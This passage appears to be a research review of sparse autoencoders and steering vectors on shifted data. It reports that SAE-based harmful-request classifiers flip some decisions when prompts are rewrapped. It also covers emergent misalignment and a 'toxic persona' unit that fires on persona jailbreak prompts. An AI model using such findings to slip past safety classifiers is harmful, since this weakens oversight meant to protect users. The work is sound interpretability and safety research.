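On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, a linear classifier on the original image embeddings had an F1 of about 0.998. The best combinations of units reached 0.897 with Top-K SAEs and 0.752 with ReLU SAEs. This comparison probably makes the SAEs look worse than they are. The linear classifier was scored on the same images it was trained on, and Zhang and colleagues say the two methods didn't get the same amount of supervision. Training could also adjust the linear classifier's weights to fit the labels, while the SAE method could only choose which units had to be active.

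To test whether the units exclude outliers, the researchers generated artificial embeddings outside the range of the real data. When these embeddings made up 20% of the data used to choose the units, the selected groups of units wrongly accepted only 2.2% of them on Imagenette and 0.6% on a set of Yelp reviews.

But giving the artificial points more weight in the selection reduced retention. On Imagenette, the error on familiar data rose from 0.041 to 0.066 with ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 with Top-K SAEs. The increase on Yelp was much smaller. The artificial points lay in random directions, so they may have been easier to reject than real images of something similar to the concept.

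To test coverage, the researchers removed one class, tench (a fish), from the SAE's training data. They then used labelled tench images to look for a combination of the SAE's units that could detect tench.

| SAE | F1 with tench in the training data | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

A concept without its own unit can still be partly detectable. When the ReLU combination flagged an image as tench, it was right 94% of the time (precision 0.94), but it missed 39% of the tench images (recall 0.61). In the same test, the error on the other nine classes barely changed. Tench was the easiest of the ten classes for a linear classifier to separate, so a less distinctive missing class might be harder to detect.

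### Changing the text around a request

New data can also be the same request with a different introduction. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, made small changes to 1,000 prompts and compared which units were active in 27 SAEs from eight language models, always at the last token of a phrase that stayed the same.

Their overlap score is the number of units active in both versions of a prompt divided by the number active in at least one. The examples below start from the sentence "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater."

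| Change | Example | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | Add a sentence about an office window | 0.38 |
| Distracting context | Add a remark about bicycles, with advice to ignore it | 0.36 |
| Instruction wrapper | Add a request to restate and answer the text | 0.39 |
| Format wrapper | Put "Prompt:" in front | 0.38 |
| Punctuation | Add a comma after "tickets" | 0.69 |
| Word substitution | Replace "Maya" with "Olivia" | 0.78 |

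If 60 units are active before the change and 60 are active after it, an overlap of 0.38 means that about 33 units are active both times. Adding "Prompt:" replaces almost half of the active units, while changing the name of the person in the sentence replaces about an eighth.

Some units should change even if the SAEs work correctly, because a model's activation for a word also contains information about the preceding text. In Pythia-70M, stopping the model from attending to the added context reduced the response to less than a tenth of its original size. The overlap score also treats a barely active unit the same as a strongly active one, so small fluctuations can make the change look larger than it is.

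Mei and Ma tested the practical effect with classifiers that use SAE units to detect harmful requests in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the classifiers on unchanged prompts and froze the weights wᵢ and the threshold. If a change to the prompt alters the scaled value of unit i by Δzᵢ, the classifier's score changes by

Σ wᵢΔzᵢ.

The decision changes if this sum pushes the score across the threshold. AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every type of change, but 4.2% to 9.5% of decisions changed. The classifiers still ranked requests well, but their frozen thresholds were less reliable for requests near the boundary.

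A small group of units caused many of these errors. For each prompt and type of change, the researchers picked up to 20 units with large, consistent responses. Restoring only those units to their original values in the classifier reversed about 72% of the errors on other versions of the prompt. The researchers didn't test probes on the raw activations, so the study doesn't show whether SAE units are less stable than the activations they come from.

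Heindrich and colleagues saw little effect when they tried five other wordings of the instructions around the SQuAD questions. The two results are compatible, because the units that matter for a task can remain stable while many others change. The new wordings were also similar to the original and added no new context.

### What could explain the mixed results

The favourable vision results and the negative language results come from different tests. Olson and colleagues used every unit and fitted their SAEs to the same ImageNet data used to train the classifiers. Smith and colleagues used at most 50 units, from SAEs originally fitted to general text. An SAE can preserve most of the information about a concept even if no single unit or small group of units detects it reliably.

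The type of concept probably matters too. Detecting requests about biological weapons depends largely on vocabulary, and Kantamneni and colleagues got better results on simple tasks where the SAE had one highly relevant unit. Harmful intent may combine many concepts, and people may disagree about where its boundary lies. Smith and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for their results, but note that a vague boundary doesn't explain why the raw probe worked so well.

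Their other explanations concern the dictionary. It may represent the right concepts poorly or lack some of them, so the detector has to rely on approximations. It may also have units for accidental patterns, such as question marks, and a method that picks units by how well they separate the training examples does not favour the meaningful ones. The data used to fit the dictionary affects which concepts get a unit, which is consistent with the improvement after training on chat data. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also cite earlier work in specialised fields, where SAE units for medical questions and pathology images transferred more reliably.

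Barin-Pacela and colleagues mainly study familiar concepts in new combinations. These combinations can also make a raw probe fail. Suppose a model represents three concepts along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Every training example contains either the first two concepts, giving (1, 1), or the last two, giving (−0.6, 0.2). A probe for the first concept could have weights (2, 1), which give these activations scores of 3 and −1, so a threshold of 1 separates them perfectly. If a new example contains the first and third concepts, its activation is (0.4, −0.8) and its score is 0, so the probe wrongly classifies the first concept as absent.

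A sparse decomposition with the correct three directions would solve this case. Of all the ways to rebuild (0.4, −0.8) from non-negative unit values, the one with the smallest sum sets the first and third units to 1 and the second to 0. But an SAE has to learn the directions from training data in which the first concept never occurs without the second, so it could easily merge the two, as in the example of the dog and labrador units.

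Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data with known concepts to test whether the problem lay in the SAE's encoder or its dictionary. They replaced the encoder with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best unit values separately for each input. FISTA didn't close the gap on new combinations when it used the SAE's dictionary, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary. The main problem was therefore that the SAE had learned the wrong directions for its dictionary.

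*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar failure on artificial data. Three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true concepts, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

In real models, it's harder to tell how much of the failure has this cause. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that a separately learned dictionary, combined with a search for each input, beat Top-K SAEs on all eight datasets they tried with Gemma-2-2B. But those datasets come from SAEBench's ordinary detection test, which isn't designed to test new combinations of concepts.

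## Whether steering still works on new inputs

On new data, a unit may still steer well even if it no longer detects its concept reliably, or it may detect the concept but affect the output differently when the surrounding text changes. Most tests of steering on new data use steering vectors and few use SAE units, so their results may not apply to SAE units.

### Measuring the effect of steering

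Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour and the other does not. Their score for a question is

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋),

where y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is the other answer, and a logit is the model's score for a possible next token. If m is positive, the model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour.

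They add λv to the activation at the last token, where v is the steering vector, and average m over the dataset for each of seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability, s, is the slope of the line that best fits these averages. A slope of zero means steering has no consistent effect, and a negative slope means it has the opposite of the intended effect.

To measure transfer from dataset A to dataset B, they also make a vector from B and divide one slope by the other:

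relative steerability = s(v_A, B) / s(v_B, B).

Suppose the two vectors give these average scores on B:

| λ | Vector made from A | Vector made from B |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | −4 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

On dataset B, the vector from A has a slope of 1 and the vector made for B has a slope of 2, so the relative steerability is 0.5. If the vector from A had a slope of 3 on its own dataset, it loses two-thirds of its effect on B. Part of that loss arises because B is harder to steer, even with a vector made for it. Tan and colleagues scale the vectors to the same length before comparing them, since otherwise a longer vector would look like a better one.

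Steerability measures how far the scores move, which may not be far enough to change the answer. For example, at λ = 1, the vector from A raises the score by 1, but the model still gives the other answer.

### Forty behaviours in two chat models

Tan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind on two older models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Their 40 datasets cover political and religious views, personality traits, and attitudes that matter for AI safety, such as a desire for power. To make each steering vector, they recorded the model's activations with each of the two answers filled in, then averaged the difference.

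Steering was unreliable even with the original prompts. Every dataset contained some "anti-steerable" questions, on which the vector moved the score the wrong way. In several datasets, these made up almost half of the questions.

One cause was whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled (A) or (B). Tan and colleagues had randomised this so that the vector wouldn't simply represent one of the letters, but some behaviours were still much easier to steer when that answer was (B), and others when it was (A). Suppose the slope is 3 when the answer is (B) and −1 when it is (A). The average is 1, so the vector looks useful, although it pushes the model the wrong way on half of the questions. There were similar biases for "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

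To test steering on new inputs, the researchers added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For example, in a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, one instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put the instruction either in the system prompt, which sets the model's general instructions, or at the start of the user's message. They derived some vectors from ordinary prompts and tested them on prompts with an instruction in the user's message. They derived others from prompts with an instruction in the system prompt and tested them on prompts with the opposite instruction in the user's message.

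Behaviours that were easy to steer on the original prompts generally stayed easy to steer on the new ones. The rank correlation between the two sets of prompts was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. These correlations don't show how much of the effect survives, since they would be 1 even if every slope fell by half. On average, steering was weaker on the new prompts, especially for Qwen, and a few behaviours lost much more than the rest.

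The two models also largely agreed on which behaviours were steerable, with a correlation of 0.769 on the original prompts and 0.586 on the new ones. In a smaller check on the original prompts, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-70b gave similar rankings. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. This makes it less likely that the unreliability is specific to two old models.

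Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the old and new prompts. The correlation between the difference in unsteered behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. These relationships are weak but inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

The new prompts were also quite similar to the old ones. They contained the same type of multiple-choice question, with one sentence added or changed. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a vector made from multiple-choice questions would still work in a long conversation.

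### Why some inputs move the wrong way

Later work on the same kind of data also found steering unreliable. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 of these behaviours on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and this share varied from 3% to 50% across datasets.

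Researchers made steering vectors from seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, and tested all of them on plain prompts. Every type had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. This is weak evidence that steering transfers between prompt formats, although the questions came from the same datasets. The vectors often had quite different directions, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07 between two made from the same questions with different prompts. So a behaviour may have several directions that steer it about equally well, and the prompts used to make a vector affect which one a researcher finds.

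Braun and colleagues also looked for signs that a vector would be reliable. For each question, they took the difference between the activations with the two answers and measured how closely it matched the steering vector. Suppose this difference is (2, 0) for three questions and (−2, 0) for a fourth. The average is (1, 0), which points the right way for the first three questions and the wrong way for the fourth. In their data, vectors worked better when the individual differences pointed the same way and when activations with the two answers formed clearly separate groups along the vector.

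Both checks take little extra work because they use only the examples from which the researcher makes the vector. But good agreement among those examples can't show whether the model represents the behaviour differently on new inputs. In his thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) suggests that some behaviours are too complicated for any single direction to capture. If so, adding the same vector to every activation would fail on some inputs, however carefully the researcher chose the examples.

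### Tests with SAE units

An SAE unit could transfer better than a steering vector, because its direction comes from a large and varied collection of text instead of a few hundred questions in one format. Few experiments test this by choosing a unit on one dataset and steering with it on another. AxBench tests units on new instructions, but these are the same everyday kind as the ones it uses to choose the steering strength.

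Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how consistent a unit's effect is across contexts. The study sampled 300 units in each of four language models and added each unit's direction to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. Some passages strongly activated the unit, while others didn't activate it at all. Duan then compared the change in the scores of all possible next tokens for each passage with the unit's average change. The consistency score is the average absolute cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if the changes always lie along the same line.

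Duan then tried to predict which units would steer cleanly, with consistent effects and little disturbance to other units. He used properties available before any steering, such as how close a unit's direction is to others in the dictionary. The table shows how consistent the effects were on new passages for the units predicted to steer most and least cleanly.

| Model | Best predictions | Worst predictions |
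|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 |

In the two larger models, a unit's effect on one passage was usually almost at right angles to its average effect. The predictions didn't help in those models, although in Llama they did identify units that disturbed other units less. When Hoang and colleagues removed units from Gemma-2-2B, they similarly found that very few had stable effects.

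These low scores don't mean that 80% of steering attempts fail. The comparison covers the whole vocabulary, as in Hoang and colleagues' test, so a unit could still reliably promote a few words. Duan also sampled units without checking whether they were suitable for steering, and Arad and colleagues had found that suitability differs greatly between units. The new passages came from the same Wikipedia collection, so even this test covers only new contexts, not a new kind of data.

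*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) comes closer to a transfer test. Small chat models tend to use a narrow vocabulary when asked what fascinates them. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, talks about philosophy of mind. The researchers looked for units that were more active in such answers than in others, including recipes and car repair instructions. They then turned down the top unit on eight introspective questions they hadn't used to find it, and the share of answers with the typical vocabulary fell from 64.6% to 0%.

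This is a clear success, but on a small set of questions similar to the original ones. Removing a habit is also easier than producing a new behaviour, since any edit that disrupts the text enough will remove it. The text therefore needs a separate check for damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual checks for repetition and length can miss serious damage. Some settings passed those checks with no failures even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

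They also found a unit whose effect changed with the steering strength. Its strongest examples were disclaimers like those a model might give about being an AI. Without steering, Qwen gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Turning the unit up did not produce more. At moderate strength, Qwen often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At high strength, the disclaimers disappeared. Turning the unit down also reduced them. Steerability would be misleading here, because a straight line fitted to a curve that falls on both sides could have a slope near zero.

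Image models offer little more evidence. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) tests whether an SAE's reconstruction error can predict when steering CLIP will be unreliable on shifted data, which would be useful because it requires no labels. But the paper mostly uses SAEs fitted to training images from the same task, so its main accuracy results don't show how well steering with an existing SAE works on a new image collection.

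### Steering creates unfamiliar activations

Steering can produce an unusual activation even when the prompt is ordinary. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. The set of possible prompts is countable, so prompts can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. To move one of these points exactly onto another, a steering vector would have to equal the difference between them. The proof shows that this has probability zero over a model's random initial weights, both for random directions and for vectors made from average differences. Someone could construct a vector that causes a match at one token, but the activations would almost certainly differ at the next.

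The theorem shows that no prompt can produce a steered activation, but Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a steered activation can be to one that a prompt does produce. If the two are very close, as 3.001 is to the whole number 3, later layers may still process the steered activation well. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers.

Distance matters more when a concept has a curved representation, like the circle in which language models seem to arrange the days of the week. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, and an edit moves an activation straight from (1, 0) towards the opposite point, (−1, 0). Halfway there, the activation is at (0, 0), a distance of 1 from every point on the circle, and represents no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight edits with edits that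 follow such a curve, on questions like "What is four days after Monday?" The straight edits took activations far from their usual range, while following the curve changed the model's answers smoothly and in order. Turning up a single SAE unit always moves the activation in a straight line, so it can't follow the curve.

The effect of a push also depends on where the activation starts, since a push of the same length and direction may keep one prompt's activation within the normal range and move another's outside it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the loss of output quality under steering mathematically, but it assumes, without deriving it, that outputs get worse as activations leave their normal range.

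The size of the distortion isn't enough to predict the damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared random directions with a joint edit of three SAE units in Qwen. Both made activations about 1.5 times as long as normal and turned them by about 50 degrees. After the SAE edit, 7 of 72 responses contained placeholder text instead of content, compared with 6 of 2,400 after the random edits. The random edits still reduced the variety of words by about a third. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) adds that two methods that keep an activation's length unchanged can differ in how well they steer. A check that compares only activation length before and after steering would therefore miss some failures.

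### Why an SAE misreads a steering vector

Researchers might be able to predict where a steering vector would fail if they knew which concepts it contained. But Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that passing the vector through an SAE gives misleading results, even though the vector has as many entries as an activation and so seems a suitable input. In this case, the unfamiliar input is the steering vector itself rather than a steered activation.

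They made a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it, from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B. The vector was much shorter than the activations on which the SAE had been trained. An SAE's encoder computes ReLU(Ex + c), so if x is small, the constant c largely determines which units are active. To demonstrate this, Mayne and colleagues also passed in a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts at all:

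| Unit | Value for the corrigibility vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Someone who looked up these units to find out what the vector meant would mostly be reading about the encoder's constants.

Multiplying the steering vector by 10 doesn't solve the problem, because scaling doesn't restore the large component that ordinary activations share regardless of the text. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the subtraction removes this component. For unit 4888, the component contributes a strongly negative amount, and the encoder adds a constant of about 86 to cancel it. Without the component, the constant activates the unit.

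Another problem is that SAE units can't have negative values. If a unit averages 2 on examples with the behaviour and 5 on examples without it, its contribution to the steering vector should be −3, which the SAE can't represent. Of the units active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so their contributions should also be negative.

A missing negative value can also make an unrelated unit look important. Unit 14004 was active on the prompts without corrigibility, so the vector should contain a negative amount of it. Unit 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.82), so the SAE gave it a positive value, even though it was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

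Mayne and colleagues propose passing each example through the SAE and then subtracting the unit values. This way, the SAE receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. Zhao and colleagues' denoising method uses this approach. The drawback is that every comparison includes the reconstruction errors of two activations. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a new SAE on a collection of steering vectors. It also leaves out the decoder's constant offset, so each vector is only a sum of dictionary directions.

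### Removing directions during training

A steering vector learned from narrow data can also change a model's behavior on inputs very different from that data. After fine-tuning on a narrow task, a model may behave differently in situations that the training data never mentioned. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) finds that in several such cases, training a single steering vector without changing the model's weights is enough to produce this wider change.

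The best-known harmful case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) ranks SAE units by how strongly they steer this behaviour. One of the strongest, a "toxic persona" unit, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters in the model's training text. It also fires on prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by assigning it a persona, so its meaning seems to hold across quite different kinds of text. But the ranking selects units for their effect on misalignment, so that effect isn't an independent test of transfer.

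Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) use such directions to prevent the unwanted change, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They first look for directions that stand for unwanted concepts, using either principal component analysis or an SAE. During fine-tuning, they remove each chosen direction v, scaled to length 1, from the activations:

x′ = x − (v·x)v.

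Removing the component of x = (3, 4) along v = (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0), whereas zeroing the SAE unit in the earlier example left (0.3, 0.4). The model can't use the removed direction to do better on the training examples, so training is less likely to strengthen the unwanted concept.

The researchers tested the method on emergent misalignment and on two multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue also gave the right answer during training. For emergent misalignment, it reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was learning. The researchers didn't change the training data or use examples of the unrelated questions to choose which directions to remove. This is a more demanding test of transfer than the ones with reworded prompts, although someone still had to recognise which directions stood for unwanted concepts. The researchers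 removed directions only during training, so the results don't show that turning up the same directions in a finished model would have a predictable effect.

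## Adapting a decomposition to new data

If a decomposition doesn't fit new data, researchers can retrain it, add units to it or move its existing directions. They first have to notice that the data have changed, preferably without labelling anything.

### Noticing that the data have changed

Reconstruction error is the simplest warning sign, since measuring it takes only the SAE and activations from the new data. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on educational web pages, using activations from layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B. It explained 71.9% of the variance on general text, 69.3% on United Nations debates, 57.1% on chemistry, 45.5% on Russian and 34.8% on Japanese. The drop varies between SAEs, and a public one for Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 67.2% on general text to 65.7% on Russian.

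A low error doesn't show that the units still represent the same concepts, because DUNE's error is zero even when its dog subunit responds to a violin.

Another approach is to look at which units fire. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained Top-K SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and recorded the average unit values m for each ImageNet class. For a new image, they take the class c that the classifier predicts and compare the image's unit values z with the average for that class:

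s = (z · m_c) / (‖z‖ ‖m_c‖)

They average s over the layers and flag the image if the average is below a threshold. Suppose a class has average values (3, 4, 0). An image with values (0, 4, 3) scores 16/25 = 0.64, while one with (6, 8, 0) scores 1, because the score depends only on the pattern of values, not their overall strength.

On eight collections of images unlike ImageNet, this detector averaged an AUROC of 0.924 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing detectors. With the older ResNet-50, the lead was negligible (0.896 to 0.893). Performance varied a lot between collections. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the transformer version missed 3.5% of handwritten digits but 84% of SSB-Hard, a deliberately difficult collection.

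The study also tests fairly directly whether units keep their meaning. A vision-language model labelled units from the ImageNet pictures that activated them most strongly, then judged whether the labels of the most active units fitted other images. The labels fitted familiar images more often than shifted ones, especially in later layers. So units activate on images that their labels don't describe, although the same kind of model wrote and judged the labels.

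The detector flags an image but doesn't identify which unit to distrust, and it doesn't repair the SAE. It also relies on a list of classes, which ordinary text doesn't have.

### Training on the new data

The most direct fix is to train on the new kind of data, as researchers did when they used chat data to get better units for refusal. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) proposes SAEs that each specialise in one domain. Another option is to continue training an existing SAE, but it then gets worse at what it could already do. When Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned their SAE on Russian, the variance it explained rose from 45.5% to 82.9% on Russian but fell from 71.9% to 51.7% on general text.

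That loss is less serious because researchers can keep the original SAE. Having to recheck all the old unit names is a bigger inconvenience, since any unit may have changed.

Koriagin and colleagues avoid this by adding units and leaving the old ones alone. Their method, SAE Boost, trains a second, smaller SAE to predict the first one's error, x − x̂, from the activation:

ê = D′z′, with z′ = σ(E′x + c′)

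Here σ keeps only the few largest values. The final reconstruction is x̂ + ê. The second SAE's decoder has no constant offset, so it adds nothing when none of its units is active.

In the earlier example, an SAE with no violin unit rebuilt a picture of a dog and a violin, (2, 0, 4), as (2, 0, 0). The error is (0, 0, 4), so a second SAE trained on such pictures would learn the violin direction, (0, 0, 1), and the two outputs would add up to (2, 0, 4).

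The experiments compare this method with two other ways to add 1,024 units. "Extension" trains new units inside the old SAE, and "stitching" fine-tunes a copy of that SAE and transfers the units that changed most. Each method used a billion tokens of Russian text.

| Method | General text: variance explained | General text: active units | Russian: variance explained | Russian: active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
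| No adaptation | 71.9% | 50 | 45.5% | 57 |
| SAE Boost | 71.9% | 50 | 72.5% | 62 |
| Extension | 70.8% | 52 | 74.1% | 71 |
| Stitching | 70.2% | 50 | 50.5% | 60 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.7% | 66 | 82.9% | 50 |

SAE Boost doesn't worsen results on general text, but its advantage over extension is small. Extension reconstructs Russian slightly better, but it uses nine more active units. SAE Boost also needs plenty of data, because with fewer than 100 million tokens, the added units could lower the variance explained on general text by up to 31%.

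Many of the new units seem meaningful. One from the chemistry data responds to oxygen, while the three closest units in the old SAE stand for numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. In a test of how well a unit's description predicts its activity, the new units scored 0.75 and the old ones 0.67, though the new units were tested on chemistry texts and the old ones on general text.

Because the old SAE stays frozen, its units' names remain as accurate or inaccurate as before. A unit named "island" that fires on indented code will still do so. The new units may also learn to compensate for such mistakes. Suppose the dog unit wrongly fires with a value of 1 on a violin whose activation is (0, 0, 4). The error is then (−1, 0, 4), so the new unit that best removes it points partly away from the dog direction. That unit would help reconstruct violins correctly, but steering with it would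 also suppress dogs.

### Training on the model's own text

*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem. If an SAE is trained on text unlike anything the model has learned from, some units may reflect quirks of that text rather than concepts in the model. Cho and colleagues therefore have the model write the SAE's training text, given only the marker that opens a document. They used about 100 million tokens for most models.

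The first experiment tested whether training SAEs on a model's own text makes their units more stable, using pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. On Pythia-2.8B, 29.1% of units had a close counterpart in the other run when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 22.9% for text written by a smaller Pythia model and 12.8% to 22.3% for three collections of instructions. On Pythia-1.4B, the model's own text was barely better than two of the instruction collections.

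Instruction text is an easy comparison because these models were not trained to follow instructions. The model's own text gave less stable units than ordinary web text in nine of ten comparisons, but it did better on two other measures. Fewer of its units fired often on random tokens in five of seven models, and classifiers built on its SAEs did best in 12 of 18 cases.

This approach helps with a particular shift only if the model happens to write text similar to the new data. Harmful requests, for instance, are probably rare in text that a model writes unprompted. The first tokens of Gemma-2B's samples covered only 0.4% of its vocabulary. Cho and colleagues also left out models trained to follow instructions, which most people use.

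### Measuring the mismatch with new activations

In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) keep the encoder fixed and change only the dictionary's directions. Their method, GAE, assumes that activations on new data concentrate in different directions from activations on the probing dataset.

To find those directions, they compute the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ over a dataset:

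M = E[xxᵀ]

For a unit vector u, uᵀMu is the average squared size of the activations along u. The eigenvectors of M are orthogonal, and each eigenvalue is the average squared size along its eigenvector. Finding these eigenvectors is PCA without subtracting the mean. The r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace, and the matrix Π projects an activation onto it.

A dictionary gets a subspace of the same size, spanned by the r directions that capture most of the total squared length of its columns. The faithfulness gap is the distance between the two projections:

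Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_D‖

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are at right angles.

In a two-dimensional example with r = 1, the activations have eigenvalue 9 along (1, 0) and eigenvalue 1 along (0, 1). The dictionary's main direction is (0.866, 0.5), which is 30 degrees from (1, 0). The rows of Π_new are (1, 0) and (0, 0), and those of Π_D are (0.75, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.25). The squared differences between matching entries add up to 0.5, so the gap is √0.5, or about 0.707.

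The first of two propositions limits how far the active subspace can move between datasets:

‖Π_new − Π_old‖ ≤ (2/g) ‖M_new − M_old‖

where g is the difference between the rth eigenvalue of M_old and the next one. If the old data had the same eigenvalues but a main direction at 30 degrees, the two matrices would differ by 5.66 and g would be 8. The limit is then 1.41, twice the actual distance. A large change in M doesn't have to mean any rotation, though. Doubling the length of every activation would multiply M by four and leave the active subspace where it was.

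The second proposition connects the gap to the loss from projecting new activations onto the dictionary's subspace. In the example, the average squared length is 10. Projecting onto (1, 0) keeps 9 and loses 1, which is the best any single direction can do. Projecting onto the dictionary's main direction keeps 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7 and loses 3, an excess of 2. In general,

½(λ_r − λ_{r+1})Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ½(λ_1 − λ_d)Δ²

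where the λs are the eigenvalues of M_new in descending order. In the plane, both limits equal ½ × 8 × 0.5 = 2, so they give the excess exactly. With hundreds of dimensions they can be far apart.

### Rotating the dictionary and refitting it

GAE's first step is to rotate the dictionary into the new active subspace:

D̃ = U_new T U_Dᵀ D

The columns of U_D are the main directions of the dictionary, and those of U_new are the main directions of the new data. U_Dᵀ reduces each unit's direction to r coordinates, T rotates or reflects these, and U_new places the result in the new active subspace. The method picks the T that keeps D̃ closest to D, a problem that has an exact solution. The gap is then zero, apart from errors in estimating the new subspace.

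The rotation can also make different units identical. Suppose the dictionary in the plane has two units, with directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). The dictionary's main direction is halfway between them, at 30 degrees, and each unit has a component of 0.866 along it. The first step turns both directions into (0.866, 0).

The second step refits the directions to the new activations. It keeps every unit value z as the old encoder computes it and minimises

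average ‖x − Dz − b‖² + λ₁‖(I − Π_new)D‖² + λ₂‖D − D̃‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises any part of a direction outside the new active subspace, and the third keeps the dictionary near its rotated version. The refit also has an exact solution, so GAE needs no gradient training. It uses about 2,000 prompts to estimate the subspace and 2,048 activations for the refit, all without labels.

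### Tests on three language models

Lim and colleagues tested the method on SAEs and transcoders for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, with 32 units per dimension. The new data were web text from after each model's training (a temporal shift), financial filings (a domain shift) and prompts from HaluEval designed to cause hallucinations (an adversarial shift). They also tested a public 131,072-unit SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, but only on HaluEval.

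Their main score measures how much the prediction of a word depends on the 32 most important units:

score = (ℓ_all − ℓ_rest) / |ℓ_all − ℓ_none|

Here ℓ_all is the word's logit with every unit present, ℓ_rest is its logit after removing the 32 units, and ℓ_none is its logit after removing every unit. If these are 10, 4 and 2, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. The score can exceed 1 if the remaining units together lower the word's logit. The table includes the best result from four trained alternatives: fine-tuning, retraining, SAE Boost and training on the model's own text.

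| Model and method | Shift | No adaptation | Best trained alternative | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | Temporal | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | Domain | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | Adversarial | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| GPT-2, SAE | Temporal | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 |
| GPT-2, SAE | Domain | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2, SAE | Adversarial | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 |
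| Pythia, transcoder | Temporal | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia, transcoder | Domain | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 |
| Pythia, transcoder | Adversarial | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 |
| Pythia, SAE | Temporal | 1.536 | 1.681 | 1.677 |
| Pythia, SAE | Domain | 1.690 | 1.848 | 1.946 |
| Pythia, SAE | Adversarial | 1.425 | 1.880 | 1.885 |
| Llama, SAE | Adversarial | 0.7892 | 0.7913 | 0.7936 |

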